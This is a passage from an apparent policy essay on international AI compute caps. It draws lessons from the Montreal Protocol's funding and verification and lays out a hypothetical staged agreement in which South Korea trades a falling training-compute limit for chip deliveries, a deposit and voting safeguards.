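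The fund covers the extra cost of switching away from a restricted chemical and pays for the largest closures as they happen. In 1999, the committee approved $150 million for China and $82 million for India to shut down their CFC production over about ten years. Each yearly instalment depended on proof that the country had made the agreed cut, so neither side had to trust the other with more than a small part of the bargain at a time.

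The treaty also protects developing countries that can't comply because finance or technology hasn't arrived. Such a country may notify the other parties, which must then meet to decide what to do. Until they meet, they can't begin proceedings against it for breaking the rules. The treaty also required a review of developing countries' situation by 1995, before their first limits took effect. The NPT has no similar provisions for a state that feels it has not received its share under Article IV.

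Substitutes made this much easier than it would be in an AI bargain. Families don't care which gas cools their refrigerator. Engineers could therefore work out what it cost to convert a factory, and the country lost almost nothing once the fund had paid. Large chemical companies also expected the ban to create a market for replacements they could sell. Even so, Indian firms complained that the owners of one important substitute, HFC-134a, asked far too much for the technology.

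No known substitute does everything a larger model could do. Better methods and longer use of existing models would make up for some of the loss, but nobody can calculate what it would cost to replace a discovery that a forbidden model might have led to. The leading companies would lose their most valuable future product, with nothing to sell in its place. The owner of a large model built before the cap would also keep a lasting military or scientific advantage, which no country got from decades of using CFCs.

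Violations of a compute cap would also be harder to detect. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that someone was again making CFC-11, which every country had banned. Later measurements traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A hidden training run leaves no gas for foreign scientists to measure, so members of a compute cap would rely more heavily on inspectors and each other's cooperation.

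### An agreement for a state above the line

South Korea's A.X K2 took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a cap of 10²⁴ would stop Korea from repeating that run. Suppose the United States and China offer Korea $1 billion a year in chips, model access and research grants if it signs. The amounts and dates that follow are invented. Korea's limit would fall in steps, each tied to a delivery of those benefits.

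| Time | What the United States and China do | Korea's limit for a new run (FLOP) | Chips delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Stop all new runs above 10²⁴ and pay the deposit | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5,000 |
| 6 months | Let inspectors confirm that they have stopped | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10,000 |
| 12 months | Pass another inspection | 2 × 10²⁴ | 15,000 |
| 18 months | Pass another inspection | 10²⁴ | 20,000 |

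At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, each delivery is worth $155 million. If one failed to arrive, Korea's limit would stay where it was. If Korea broke its limit, the leading states would have risked at most one more delivery. The delay also poses little safety risk to them, because 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well below what American companies have already used for their largest models. A ten-year delay like the one in the Montreal Protocol would be too long, since better methods could produce a far more capable model with the same amount of compute.

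Korea could keep its existing models and use up to 10²⁴ FLOP a year to upgrade them, which would be enough to train A.X K2 on about 5 trillion more tokens. The limit of 10²³ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow about 500 billion tokens.

Korea's 20,000 chips could reach the cap in about 35 hours at 40% of peak speed, so they would have to sit in a monitored centre that runs models and small experiments. Gomes suggests triggers for closer inspection that would suit such a site, including a missed report or computing patterns that don't match the operator's declared work.

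The remaining terms deal with what happens after the last delivery, when Korea has less to withhold.

| Term | What the agreement would provide | What it guards against | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery together with restraint | No step down until the chips are running in Korea | Leaders that collect restraint and don't pay | A stop in benefits after the last step |
| Automatic funding | A yearly fee on every monitored chip, due before the agency renews a data centre's permit | A parliament that leaves the money out of its budget | A government that orders its companies not to pay |
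| Assets in a third country | A deposit of $4.2 billion and the weights of an older model | Default once Korea can no longer restart quickly | Pressure on the host, or weights that become outdated |
| Equal votes on thresholds | Any lasting change needs both leading states and a majority of the other members | New rules that Washington and Beijing make alone | Deadlock, or a majority that ignores Korea |
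| Dated reviews | A review every two years, and an end after six unless both groups renew | Second rank that continues by default | A head start for the leaders when the cap ends |
| Leaders first | The stops and inspections in the schedule | Dated duties for Korea and vague ones for the leaders | A training run that inspectors don't find |
| Release | A return to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if benefits are 90 days late | Duties that continue after the benefits stop | Loss of the skills Korea would need to use its freedom |

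The agency holding the deposit should pay Korea as soon as a delivery or service stops, whether or not the supplier had good cause, and let the parties argue about the reason afterwards. In a repeat of the 19-day cut-off of June 2026, Korea could buy a substitute service at once but would not regain its right to train, because that right would return only after 90 days.

If late payments freed Korea from the cap altogether, a dispute about money could end a safety agreement, and a leading state that wanted the cap to fail could make that happen by not paying. Limiting the release to a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁴ gives Korea something of value while the other members keep most of their protection. But it also weakens the threat against late payers, so the agreement has to rely more on the deposit.

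Equal voting could slow decisions in an emergency. Korea could accept a narrower version of the emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft, one that lets the head of the technical body lower the cap for every country but never raise it. *Governing dual-use technologies* notes that the IAEA's board reserves seats for countries with advanced nuclear programs and for regions. A similar council could run inspections, where technical experience matters, while the two groups of members vote separately on the threshold.

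It also matters who hands out the benefits. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests an international AI agency that monitors members and promotes access for them. Combining the two roles saves money and lets inspectors confirm that chips have arrived. But a government under suspicion could lose its benefits before anyone had proved a breach, and the Non-Aligned Movement already warns against political interference in the IAEA's aid. It would be safer for Korea if a separate committee handed out the benefits, with equal numbers from both groups, like the one that runs the Multilateral Fund.

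The $4.2 billion deposit offsets only what a leading state could save by cutting benefits. The state might still break the cap if it expected a new model to bring it $500 billion or a decisive military advantage, and no deposit that another government could hold would outweigh that. Korea would then depend on early warning from inspectors and on the other leading state's reaction. Its own protection would be the engineers, upgraded models and running chips it had kept at home.
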